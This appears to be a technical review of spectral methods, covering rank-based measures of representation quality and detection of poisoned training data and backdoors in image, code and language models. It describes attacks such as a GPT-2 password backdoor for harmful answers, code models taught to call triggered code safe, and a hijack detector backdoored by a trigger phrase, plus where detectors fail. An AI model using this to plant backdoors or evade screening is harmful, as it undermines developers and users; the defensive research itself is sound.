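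The examiner takes n images and makes q views of each. Let e be the embedding of one view, μₓ the average embedding of image x over its views, and μ the average over all images. The calculation uses three matrices:

- Between images: B = average of (μₓ − μ)(μₓ − μ)ᵀ
- Within images: V = average of (e − μₓ)(e − μₓ)ᵀ + δI
- Combined: L = V^(−1/2) B V^(−1/2)

Here I is the identity matrix, and δ is a small constant that keeps V invertible. LiDAR is the effective rank of L, computed from its eigenvalues.

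For example, suppose embeddings vary along two directions. The first has a variance of 4 between images and 1 between views of the same image, while the second has 0.04 between images and 4 between views. The total variances are 5 and 4.04, so RankMe on the views would be almost exactly 2. The eigenvalues of L are about 4 and 0.01, which give a LiDAR of only 1.02, because the second direction hardly helps to tell images apart.

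LiDAR needs more computation than RankMe. Thilak and colleagues used 1,000 images with 50 views each for three training methods, 5,000 images with 10 views each for SimCLR, and 10,000 images with 10 views each for VICReg. The examiner also has to know how the developers made the training views.

They compared the measures using Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of models. If C pairs have the same order by the measure and by probe accuracy, and D pairs have opposite orders, τ is (C − D)/(C + D). A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs agree. They also tried RankMe on altered training views instead of the original images:

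| Training method | RankMe | RankMe on altered views | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, settings on a grid | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, end of training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

I-JEPA and data2vec train two copies of the encoder, and the last two columns use the copy called the student. LiDAR had the highest correlation in four of the five rows. Changing only the inputs to RankMe achieved part of LiDAR's improvement over RankMe, and gave the highest correlation for I-JEPA with random settings.

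LiDAR's reliability also depends on where it is measured. For VICReg, Thilak and colleagues had to use the representations, because LiDAR did far worse on the embeddings and could even correlate negatively with accuracy. An examiner without labels could not tell which to use for a new training method.

### Comparisons between published models

Developers usually publish a model without its projector, so Arputharaj and colleagues computed RankMe on representations. When they pooled all their models, RankMe's rank correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 across six datasets. The correlation was much stronger within each of four architecture families, reaching 0.94 in one case, and was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of family and dataset.

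This seems to support RankMe for comparing similar models, but models with more output dimensions can have a higher rank, and they are often larger and more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of dimensions, only one of the 24 correlations was significantly positive, while eight were significantly negative. Much of RankMe's success in this comparison may therefore come from the number of output dimensions, which an examiner can read directly from the model's specification.

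The normalized measure did better among the 32 self-supervised models, with significant positive correlations of 0.50 to 0.61 on three of the six datasets. This fits RankMe's original purpose, which was to evaluate self-supervised models. Most of the other models were trained on labels and had no comparable safeguard against collapse.

Intrinsic dimension, which is not a spectral measure, was the most consistent measure in the study. It uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours to estimate how many coordinates are needed to describe the data locally. Lower values went with higher accuracy on all six datasets. A representation can have both a low intrinsic dimension and a high rank. For example, a curve that winds through a hundred directions has a high rank, but one coordinate is enough to locate any point along it.

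### Why a high rank is not enough

Activations can have a high effective rank without containing any information about the input. If an encoder gave 25,600 images independent random outputs in 2,048 dimensions, the Marchenko-Pastur law implies that the effective rank would be about 99% of the maximum.

Useful processing can also lower the rank, because a network has to discard irrelevant detail. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) measured the entropy of activation spectra throughout several language models. In models that predict the next token, the entropy dipped in the middle layers. Yet the best layer for 32 text-embedding tasks was often near the middle, and using it instead of the final layer raised average scores by 2% to 16%. BERT, which predicts masked words from the text on both sides, had a much flatter entropy profile. A rank that looks like collapse in one layer or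 architecture may therefore be normal in another.

Effective rank also depends on the inputs. Garrido and colleagues found that the same encoder's effective rank was roughly half as high on other image datasets as on ImageNet. The ordering of encoders stayed almost the same, so models can still be compared if they all receive the same inputs.

Another choice is whether to subtract the average activation first. RankMe does not, so a large average appears as one dominant singular value and lowers the rank. A change in that average can raise or lower RankMe even if the variation between inputs stays the same.

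### Activation rank while language models train

Language models can be used to test directly whether rank rises as a model improves. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) ran about 10,000 text sequences through each of a series of saved OLMo-2 and Pythia checkpoints and recorded the final layer's activation at the last token. It computed effective rank from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, whereas RankMe uses singular values.

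The training loss fell almost steadily, but the rank went through three phases:

1. During the initial warm-up, it fell rapidly, and the models produced repetitive text.
2. It then rose two- to threefold. Over this period, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data.
3. Later it fell again, while accuracy on factual questions rose sharply.

The rank therefore rose while the models memorized short phrases and fell while they gained much of their factual accuracy. An examiner who treated a falling rank as a fault would have raised a false alarm during one of the most productive parts of training. The phases also don't follow a fixed timetable, since the larger OLMo-2 model's rank went through further rises and falls later.

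Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small mathematical model trained by gradient descent. The model first separates the common tokens, then its activations spread into more directions, and finally it reuses the dominant directions to represent the rare tokens. The final compression appeared only when some tokens were much more common than others and the activations had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. This is a plausible explanation for the phases in real models, but the small model is linear and far simpler than a transformer.

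Another experiment shows that variance is a poor guide to importance. Removing the ten directions with the most variance from OLMo-2 7B's activations barely changed its accuracy on a science quiz, from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten directions reduced accuracy to 15.5%.

After pretraining, developers adapt a language model in several stages. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3.1 series, the rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. It rose again during direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to math problems.

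The final stage, reinforcement learning, made the model more reliable but less varied. On competition mathematics, the model then solved more problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. Li and colleagues stress that these links are correlations, and the reinforcement learning result comes from one series of models.

*SLPO* (2026) reports a similar fall in models that reason through a sequence of internal activation vectors instead of written words. After reinforcement learning on final outcomes, the effective rank of these sequences fell for every tested combination of base model, dataset and training method, although consecutive vectors became more distinct. A falling rank thus seems to be common when reinforcement learning works as intended, so it can't indicate reward hacking on its own.

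### The influence of training settings

Two language models can also differ in rank because their developers chose different training settings. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with up to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They focused on the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activations into a score for each possible token. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised its effective rank without reliably improving performance. The rank of the final activations varied less and didn't explain the differences in performance either.

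Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, found that models trained with different batch sizes had different activation spectra even at the same loss. They used the spectra from early in training to predict how many tokens each run would need to reach a target loss. Runs whose eigenvalues decayed more slowly over a limited range, such as the 100th to the 200th, needed fewer tokens. The rank correlation between decay rate and tokens needed averaged 0.97 within families of 12-layer models and 0.95 for models with 36 or 48 layers.

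This is a promising but narrow way to choose a batch size. Most of the larger families had about four batch sizes, and a random ranking of four is perfect one time in 24. The researchers also measured larger models over a different range of eigenvalues, and in 36-layer models the early and middle layers gave weak or contradictory predictions. The decay rate predicts how efficiently a run will learn compared with other runs in its family, but it doesn't predict whether a finished model has a fault.

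### When a change within one run is informative

Tracking the rank over one training run avoids many of these problems, because the architecture, training method and number of dimensions stay the same. If the examiner also fixes the layer, inputs and formula, any change in rank must come from the training. But the rank also changes during healthy training, so the examiner needs to know its normal trajectory.

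In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) tested this approach on images that a simulator generated from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. A small encoder learned from pairs of images with the same factors. At each checkpoint, Kakati measured how well a linear model could recover the factors from the encoder's outputs. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the linear model's performance rose, then fell abruptly and did not return to its peak.

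RankMe did not reveal the loss of information. Kakati examined 13 declining runs in detail, and RankMe was higher at the end than before the decline in all of them. After subtracting the average activation, it was still higher in 11. In nearly every run, the encoder had lost one particular combination of the three factors and kept the others. The remaining variation could spread more evenly over the available directions, which raised the rank even though the outputs had become less informative.

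Automatic alarms did little better. Kakati ran three standard methods for detecting sudden changes on RankMe, LiDAR, alpha-ReQ and other label-free measures. Even the best combinations, chosen afterwards, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline starting in only 9 of 26 cases. The checkpoint with the highest RankMe always came after the decline had begun. Selecting by alpha-ReQ tended to give earlier checkpoints, which helped in declining runs but missed later learning in healthy ones.

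The experiment shows that rank can rise while an encoder loses much of the information it had learned. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because it used one simulator and small encoders, and an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of the same images did not decline.

A sudden fall in rank may be more informative than a rise. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the loss of Pythia-14M, a small language model, worsened late in training just as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix dropped sharply. Their own closely matched model had neither problem. Another version, trained with less data and smaller batches, reached a low rank gradually, and its loss did not worsen. The speed of the fall may therefore matter more than how low the rank gets, but this comparison involves only three runs and uses a weight matrix rather than activations.

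An abrupt fall in activation rank is a good reason to test a checkpoint, especially if comparable runs had no such fall at the same stage. A difference in final rank between two unrelated models is much weaker evidence of a fault, because it could come from width, batch size or training stage.

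## Finding poisoned training examples in activation spectra

Effective rank condenses a network's activations into one number, but finding poisoned training examples requires a separate score for each example. Tran and colleagues compute this score from the direction in which a class's activations vary most. They assume that the attacker can corrupt the training data and knows how the developer will train the network, but doesn't do the training.

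### The spectral signatures algorithm

The method relies on the network learning to respond strongly to the trigger, which should set the poisoned examples apart from the genuine members of their assigned class. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Choose a layer and collect its activations for all training examples with a given label.
3. Subtract the average activation of that group.
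4. Find the top singular direction, along which the activations vary most.
5. Score each example by the squared component of its activation along that direction, and remove the examples with the highest scores.
6. After repeating steps 2 to 5 for every label, train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

This method works even when the labels are false, and it doesn't require a list of poisoned examples. But it does require the training data, so someone who has only the finished model has to look for traces of poisoning in the weights instead.

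The algorithm removes 1.5 times the examiner's upper limit on the number of poisoned examples from every class, whether or not the class contains any poison. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, so a limit of 250 means removing 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total. If the attacker added 250 poisoned images to one class, at least 93% of the removed images are clean. The algorithm can clean a poisoned dataset this way, but the removals don't show whether the dataset was poisoned.

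### When the top direction reveals the poison

Suppose that a share ε of a class is poisoned, and that the average activations of the poisoned and clean examples are a distance d apart. If both groups have variance s² along the line between the two averages, the total variance along that line is

s² + ε(1 − ε)d².

With 5% poison, ε(1 − ε) is 0.0475. Let s² be 1, and suppose that the class has a natural variance of 3 in some unrelated direction, for example because its images differ in background:

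| Shift d | Variance along the poison direction | Largest natural variance | Does the top direction reveal the poison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.19 | 3 | No |
| 6.5 | 3.01 | 3 | Barely |
| 8 | 4.04 | 3 | Yes |

At a shift of 8, the scores of the two groups hardly overlap. The poisoned examples lie on average 7.6 units from the overall mean and the clean ones 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1. At a shift of 5, the groups are still five standard deviations apart along the line between them, but the algorithm misses the poison because it scores examples along the background direction, where the two groups look alike.

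Poisoned examples are harder to find when they are rarer. If only 1% of the class is poisoned, a shift of 8 gives a variance of 1.63, and the shift would have to exceed 14 to produce the top direction.

Tran and colleagues also proved that if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and d² is at least 6σ²/ε, then some threshold along the top direction puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. In the example, σ² is 3, so this guarantee requires a shift of about 19. That is more than the example needs, because the guarantee has to hold for distributions of any shape.

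### The original results on small images

In 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues marked images from one class with a pixel, an X or an L, and labelled them as another class, the target. They added 250 or 500 of these images to the target class's 5,000 clean ones. The trained networks classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, but assigned most marked images to the target class.

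After one round of removal and retraining, the attacks succeeded about as rarely as they would against a network trained on clean data. The weakest attack in the main results had a 74% success rate before removal. The algorithm missed 57 of that attack's 250 poisoned images, but retraining still reduced the success rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The algorithm usually missed far fewer poisoned images from stronger attacks, as one would expect if learning the trigger creates the signature.

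The method did not work on raw pixels, so it depends on what the network has learned. It worked on many of the later layers, and the researchers reported results for the layer where it removed the most poisoned examples on average. An examiner without a list of poisoned examples can't choose a layer that way.

They also tried to hide the poison by merging cats and dogs into a more varied class of pets. The algorithm still removed every poisoned car from that class. However, these were favourable cases because the triggers were simple and the poisoned images had visibly wrong labels.

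### Poisoned images with hidden triggers

An attacker can also poison a class with images that look normal and have correct labels. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) slightly changed the pixels of ordinary images of the target class until the activations resembled those of a triggered image from another class. The trigger never appears in the training data, and the attacker reveals it only when using the finished model.

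One experiment used ten pairs of ImageNet classes and added 100 poisoned images to the 800 clean ones in each pair's target class. The two-way classifiers trained on this data correctly identified 98.2% of clean test images but only 43.7% of those containing the trigger.

Saha and colleagues then applied spectral signatures, with the advantage of knowing which class was poisoned. The method removed the 135 highest-scoring images from each target class. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the removed images was poisoned, and in the other two, 55 and 8 were.

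Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones per pair. In most pairs, the poisoned images therefore had unusually low scores, so they lay near the middle of the class along the top direction. The researchers designed the attack to pass human inspection, not to evade this test.

The experiment is limited because Saha and colleagues trained only the final layer of a pretrained network. The activations came from the other layers, which never learned from the poisoned examples, so training could not have amplified the trigger in the way Tran and colleagues expect.

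### SPECTRE: rescaling the clean variation

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem of measuring in the wrong direction by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example with a shift of 5, whitening reduces the background variance from 3 to 1 but leaves the variance along the poison direction at 2.19, so the poison direction now has the largest variance.

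The rescaling has to use the covariance of the clean examples alone. The ordinary covariance includes the poison, so whitening with it would set the variance to 1 in every direction, including the poison's, and erase the signal. Since the examiner doesn't know which examples are clean, SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance with a robust method, which stays accurate when a small share of the data is corrupt.

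This estimator has a mathematical guarantee if the clean data follow a multidimensional bell curve and there are enough examples. The number required grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The activations in the CIFAR-10 experiments had 4,096 dimensions, whose square is almost 17 million, but each class had only about 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the k directions with the most variance before estimating the covariance.

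If k is too small, the selected directions may not include the poison direction. If k is too large, they include directions in which the clean data have extreme values that distort the estimates. The algorithm therefore tries many values of k. For each, it removes the most suspicious examples, uses the rest to whiten all the data, and computes the average outlier score. It keeps the k with the highest average, because correctly identified poison should stand out strongly.

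This choice requires no list of poisoned examples. Across the attacks, it removed 98.2% of the poison on average, compared with 98.6% for the best k chosen in hindsight. Fixing k at 100 removed 86.8% on average and only 4% in the worst case. Comparing the highest average score of each class also identified the poisoned class in every attack with a success rate above 33%. However, this procedure always selects a class, even if all of them are clean.

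SPECTRE also replaces the single top direction with a weighted score. If the whitened data have variance λ in some direction and λ₁ in the top direction, the weight for that direction is proportional to

exp(4(λ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)).

The top direction gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55. A direction with half as much excess variance gets about 7.4, and one with a variance of 1 gets a weight of 1. The score is the weighted average of an example's squared components. The weighting helps when an attacker uses several triggers, which can spread the poison over several directions. In a test with two triggers and 250 poisoned images, the weighted score missed 30 of the poisoned images, compared with 97 when using only the top direction and 69 when weighting all directions equally.

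The table shows how often the backdoor worked in networks retrained after each defence. With multiple triggers, each poisoned training image carries one of them and each test image carries them all:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
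| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Two wave patterns | 250 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 0.0% |

In the third row, filtering with spectral signatures made the attack stronger because it removed clean images, which raised the share of poisoned images in the remaining data. Tran and colleagues had usually succeeded with 250 poisoned images, so the point at which their method fails depends on the classes, trigger and network.

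Robust estimation accounts for much of the improvement. With three pixels and 125 poisoned images, the algorithm found none of the poisoned images without whitening, 37 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 123 when it whitened with the robust covariance.

Hayase and colleagues decided how many examples to remove based on the true share of poisoned examples, which a real examiner wouldn't know. SPECTRE is also less reliable against some other attacks. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on an attack against dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a much smaller synthetic one. SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples well on a dataset of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image dataset.

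Researchers also use these methods in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without sharing their data. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves, in a simplified setting, that a defence with SPECTRE as its filter prevents the model from learning backdoors. In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), each client uses spectral signatures and clustering to find suspicious examples in its own data. The server then uses generated imitations of these examples to make the model unlearn the backdoor. This reduced the attack success rate to as little as 3.88%, but the design assumes that malicious clients follow the procedure honestly after poisoning their data.

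### Poisoned training data for code models

Most users of spectral signatures keep the settings from earlier work. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those settings suit models that summarize code. The poisoned examples taught a model to describe any code containing a trigger as safe. The study compared three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of code, code generated at random from a grammar, and changes adapted to each program.

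Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% poison. The researchers tried 28 combinations of settings against each attack, varying three things:

- the number of top singular directions used for scoring, from 1 to 50
- the model that supplied the activations, CodeBERT or CodeT5
- the share of the data removed, 10% or 15%

With 1% poison, both the usual settings and the best ones reduced attack success to zero for all three triggers. The results differed more at higher rates:

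| Trigger | Poison rate | Attack success, usual settings | Attack success, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammar | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammar | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. With 1% poison, attack success averaged 10.8% when the algorithm used at least ten directions and 97.8% when it used one to three. This fits the variance formula, because rare poison adds little variance and is unlikely to produce the top direction. Le and colleagues recommend using fewer directions at higher poison rates, but the averages there were close (75.9% and 82.2% at 5% poison), with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

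Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average attack success rate from 78.4% to 67.3%. CodeBERT's activations worked better against fixed and grammar triggers, and CodeT5's worked better against adaptive ones, though the differences were again uncertain. No combination was best against every attack.

Measuring attack success requires retraining the model for every combination, so Le and colleagues looked for a proxy that takes less computation. Earlier studies used recall, the share of the poison that the algorithm removes. Le and colleagues instead recommend the share of the remaining data that is clean. Suppose two datasets have 1,000 examples each, and the algorithm removes 150 from each. In the first, it catches 90 of 100 poisoned examples, so 10 of the remaining 850 (1.2%) are poisoned. In the second, it catches 5 of 10, so 5 of the remaining 850 (0.6%) are poisoned. Recall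 is higher for the first dataset, but the second has less poison left for the model to learn from.

Across all of Le and colleagues' tests, the clean share had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the defence's success, compared with 0.31 for recall. Much of this advantage may come from pooling datasets with different poison rates, whereas a developer has only one dataset to clean. For one dataset and a fixed number of removals, both measures depend only on how much poison remains, so they must rank the settings identically. Yet among tests with 5% poison, the reported correlations are 0.57 for the clean share and −0.05 for recall, a gap that the two removal shares alone can't easily explain.

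Using the clean share avoids retraining, but computing either measure requires knowing which examples are poisoned. The average outlier score that SPECTRE uses to choose k does not require this. Even a very clean dataset can be dangerous. In a further test on the newer Qwen2.5-Coder model, more than 99.9% of the remaining data was clean, but the fixed trigger still worked every time.

### Looking for the trigger in the model's sensitivity to its inputs

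In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) mainly use the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves as the input changes. For an image classifier, each eigenvector of this matrix has one entry per pixel value, so the examiner can display it as a picture. The method requires the model and some labelled examples, but not the poisoned training data.

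A trigger is a small change to the input that greatly changes the loss. If δ is that change, g is the gradient of the loss and H is the Hessian, then

change in loss ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

When the gradient is close to zero, the second-order term must account for almost all of the change in loss. If the trigger δ lies along a single eigenvector, the corresponding eigenvalue is twice the change in loss divided by the squared length of δ. For example, changing four pixels by 0.5 each gives a squared length of 1. If this raises the loss by 4, the eigenvalue is 8, which may stand out from the other eigenvalues.

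To calculate how much poison an attack needs, Granziol and Flynn used random matrix theory on a simple linear model. The clean inputs are random numbers with unit variance, and their labels, −1 or +1, are unrelated to them. The attacker shifts a share θ of the examples by a distance α in one direction and labels them +1. For a new triggered input, the model's output follows a bell curve. Without regularization, its mean is

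μ = 2α²θ/(1 + α²θ).

When poisoned examples are rare, the variance is close to c/(1 − c), where c is the number of input features divided by the number of examples. The attack succeeds if the output is positive.

The top eigenvector of the input Hessian in this model points along the fitted weights. The theory therefore also gives its squared overlap with the trigger, which is 1 for a perfect match. With α equal to 5 and c equal to 0.1, the formulas give:

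| Poisoned share | Attack success | Squared overlap with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 56% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 88% | 0.06 |
| 5% | 99.9% | 0.41 |

Chance is 50%, so an attack can be quite effective even when the top eigenvector has a low overlap with the trigger. A trigger confined to a few pixels might still be visible, because it would be brighter than its surroundings.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Granziol and Flynn put a small mark on 10% of the images of nonzero digits and labelled them as zeros. The attack worked on 79.8% of marked images, and the mark was clearly visible in the top eigenvector. Subtracting each input's component along that eigenvector largely disabled the backdoor, with little effect on clean images.

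The signal was weaker in larger networks. As the researchers reduced the share of poisoned examples in CIFAR-10, the outlier and its overlap with the trigger disappeared well before the attack stopped working. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, but the picture of the trigger was less precise.

They also trained GPT-2 to answer harmful requests only when the prompt included a password. In the top eigenvector, the password's tokens rose from below 30,000th place to the top 100. But unrelated tokens had far larger values, so an examiner who didn't already know the password would have had trouble finding it.

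### Effective poison without a visible spike

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, offers an explanation for the delay between an attack becoming effective and becoming detectable. The paper studies kernel regression, which predicts an output by comparing the input with the training examples and can serve as a model of very wide networks. In the version with a bell-shaped similarity function of width ℓ, a cluster of poisoned examples raises the output around it like a hill. If a triggered input is a distance r from the cluster and the poison changes its output by Δ, the resulting spike in the Hessian is

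(r²/ℓ⁴)Δ².

The spike grows with the square of the poison's effect, but it shrinks to zero as the triggered input approaches the cluster, because the top of the hill is flat. If ℓ and the hill's height are both 1, the effect at a distance of 1 is 0.61 and the spike is 0.37. At a distance of 0.1, the effect rises to 0.995, but the spike falls to 0.01.

Granziol calls such attacks provably undetectable by spectral methods, but the proof covers only the part of the Hessian that comes from the output's slope. The part that comes from the output's curvature doesn't vanish on a misclassified input. At the output's peak, however, this part is the same in every direction, so it wouldn't point to the trigger.

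Activations from a CIFAR-10 network suggest that triggered inputs can come close to this situation. In the last layer before the classifier, the average triggered image from each class lay 1.1 to 1.9 units from the centre of the target class, while a typical genuine member lay about 2.2 units away. This is also a problem for spectral signatures, which need the poisoned examples to be far from the class average, so earlier layers may be a better place to look.

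In further tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks again became effective before the top eigenvector revealed them. Adding more poison did not always make the trigger easier to find, because the trigger sometimes appeared in the second or third eigenvector instead of the first. An examiner should therefore inspect several eigenvectors, though an unfamiliar trigger may be difficult to recognize among them.

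The method did well against an attack that slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a mark. The warping is hard to see, but it produced a grid pattern in the top eigenvector even when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

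## Finding backdoors in weight changes

People who download a fine-tuned model get its weights but rarely its training data, so they usually can't search the data for poisoned examples. If they also have the original model, they can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned weights and look for traces of a backdoor in the difference alone.

### Why a backdoor might concentrate the change

When a layer multiplies an input vector h by its weight matrix, each training example in plain gradient descent changes the matrix by a multiple of g hᵀ, where g is the correction that the layer's output needed. This change has only one nonzero singular value. The total change is the sum of these terms, so it reflects the inputs that occurred in training, weighted by how much the answer depended on them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) use this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* to explain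 why a trigger should leave a mark on the weights.

Suppose 100 examples each contribute a term of size 1 to a weight change. If their inputs and corrections point in unrelated directions, the weight change has 100 singular values of 1, a top share of 0.01 and a Frobenius norm of 10. Now replace five of the examples with poisoned ones that share one trigger and one response. Their terms combine into a single singular value of 5. The top share rises fivefold, to 0.05, but the Frobenius norm rises only to √120, or about 10.95. In this idealized case, the top share reveals a rare, repetitive rule much better than the Frobenius norm does.

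In real training, the contrast between poisoned and clean data is weaker. Once the model has learned the backdoor rule, the corrections shrink, so further poisoned examples change the weights little. Clean data can also produce nearly the same correction many times, for example when a model learns to answer in a fixed format.

Subtracting the original weights helps because fine-tuning changes them so little. In the small language models in Khilar's (2026) *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the change from an ordinary fine-tune was only 0.06–0.11% as large as the original weights. Adding a change to a matrix can't move any singular value by more than the change's largest singular value. Even a change concentrated in a single direction would therefore barely show in the spectrum of the full matrix. After subtraction, the examiner still has to separate the backdoor from everything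 the model learned for its ordinary task.

### A classifier for LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is itself a weight change, because the base model stays fixed. It stores the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, the product has at most 16 nonzero singular values, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute them from a 16 by 16 matrix without decomposing the full product.

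The method computes five statistics for each changed matrix: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the top share, the entropy of the singular values, and the kurtosis of the matrix entries. Attention has four matrices (query, key, value and output), so each adapter gets 20 numbers. A logistic classifier multiplies each standardized number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

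For each of three model families, the researchers built a classifier from 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones. The clean adapters covered eight datasets, including general instructions, mathematics and code. The poisoned adapters used either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" as a trigger, at poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. All three classifiers were 100% accurate on new adapters.

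No single statistic came close to this in all three families. The table gives each one's AUC on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four matrices:

| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Top share | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

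Top share and entropy did much better than the two measures of size, as the idealized example predicts. But the best statistic was different in each model family, and on Llama it was kurtosis. Kurtosis isn't a spectral statistic, since shuffling a matrix's entries would leave it unchanged. Each AUC also uses whichever direction worked better, treating either high or low values as the sign of a backdoor, so a useless statistic would score slightly above 0.5.

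The researchers also converted the main direction of change in Llama's output matrix into a list of the tokens it promotes. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a form of "HACK" ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20. The classifier still made no errors on a test set that included attacks this weak, so it doesn't depend on the backdoor's response being readable in the list.

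Several features of the experiment made the task easier than screening adapters from a public site. The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers and range of poisoning rates as the calibration set, and the clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration. Real adapters often change many layers, but the researchers applied LoRA only to the 21st layer, so the whole backdoor had to fit into the four matrices that the classifier examined.

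A defender would also have to train poisoned adapters for every new base model, because adapter statistics differed more between model families than between clean and poisoned ones.

### Larger models and random seeds

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested 19 single-number measures on adapters that changed seven matrices in every layer. The adapters classified prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model. The backdoor made them label a malicious prompt harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough for a 100% success rate.

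The best measure at this size was how unevenly the change was spread over the adapter's 196 matrices. The examiner adjusts each matrix's Frobenius norm for its dimensions, then takes the standard deviation across the matrices. It ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for four clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ for 30 poisoned ones. This separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1), but the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

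Entropy, which measures concentration, was lower in the poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 0.92 for the matrices in the feed-forward blocks. Several other measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. The paper concludes that the data decisively reject the idea of a backdoor confined to a few directions, but the entropy result makes that conclusion too strong. The number of matrices may explain why concentration worked better for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. A backdoor confined to four matrices has to account for more of the change in each than one that can spread over 196.

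None of the 19 measures worked well on Qwen2.5-7B, and none had an AUC above 0.70. The AUC of the measure that did best on the smaller model fell from 1 to 0.645. Backdoors were also easier to install than in the smaller model, with 15 poisoned examples giving a 96% success rate.

Most of the variation at 7 billion parameters came from the random seed. Adapters trained with one seed had values from 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, whether clean or poisoned, while those trained with another had values from 6.23 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. Poisoning had raised the average by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters in the smaller model, but raised it by only a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one. The paper attributes the variation to the random initial weights, but the seed also determined the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples.

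The comparison included only four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, so the AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of roughly 0.13 and a 95% range from slightly below chance to about 0.96. The three adapters with only three poisoned examples each responded to the trigger just 6% of the time on average, so a detector could reasonably miss them. But weak backdoors don't explain the overlap, because the adapters with 15 poisoned examples had working backdoors and the same average value as the clean adapters, 6.13.

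Reese and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the TrojAI programme as a whole. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when there were reference models to compare them with. It got much worse on large models, where the backdoor's traces became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the misbehaviour, was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it needs far more computation. Both methods needed substantial rework to move between domains, such as from images to text. TrojAI ranked detectors by AUC, so these findings don't include a false positive rate.

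A single number for a whole adapter reflects both the backdoor and everything else that differs between training runs. Looking for changes that affect particular words can reduce this noise.

### Naming the trigger

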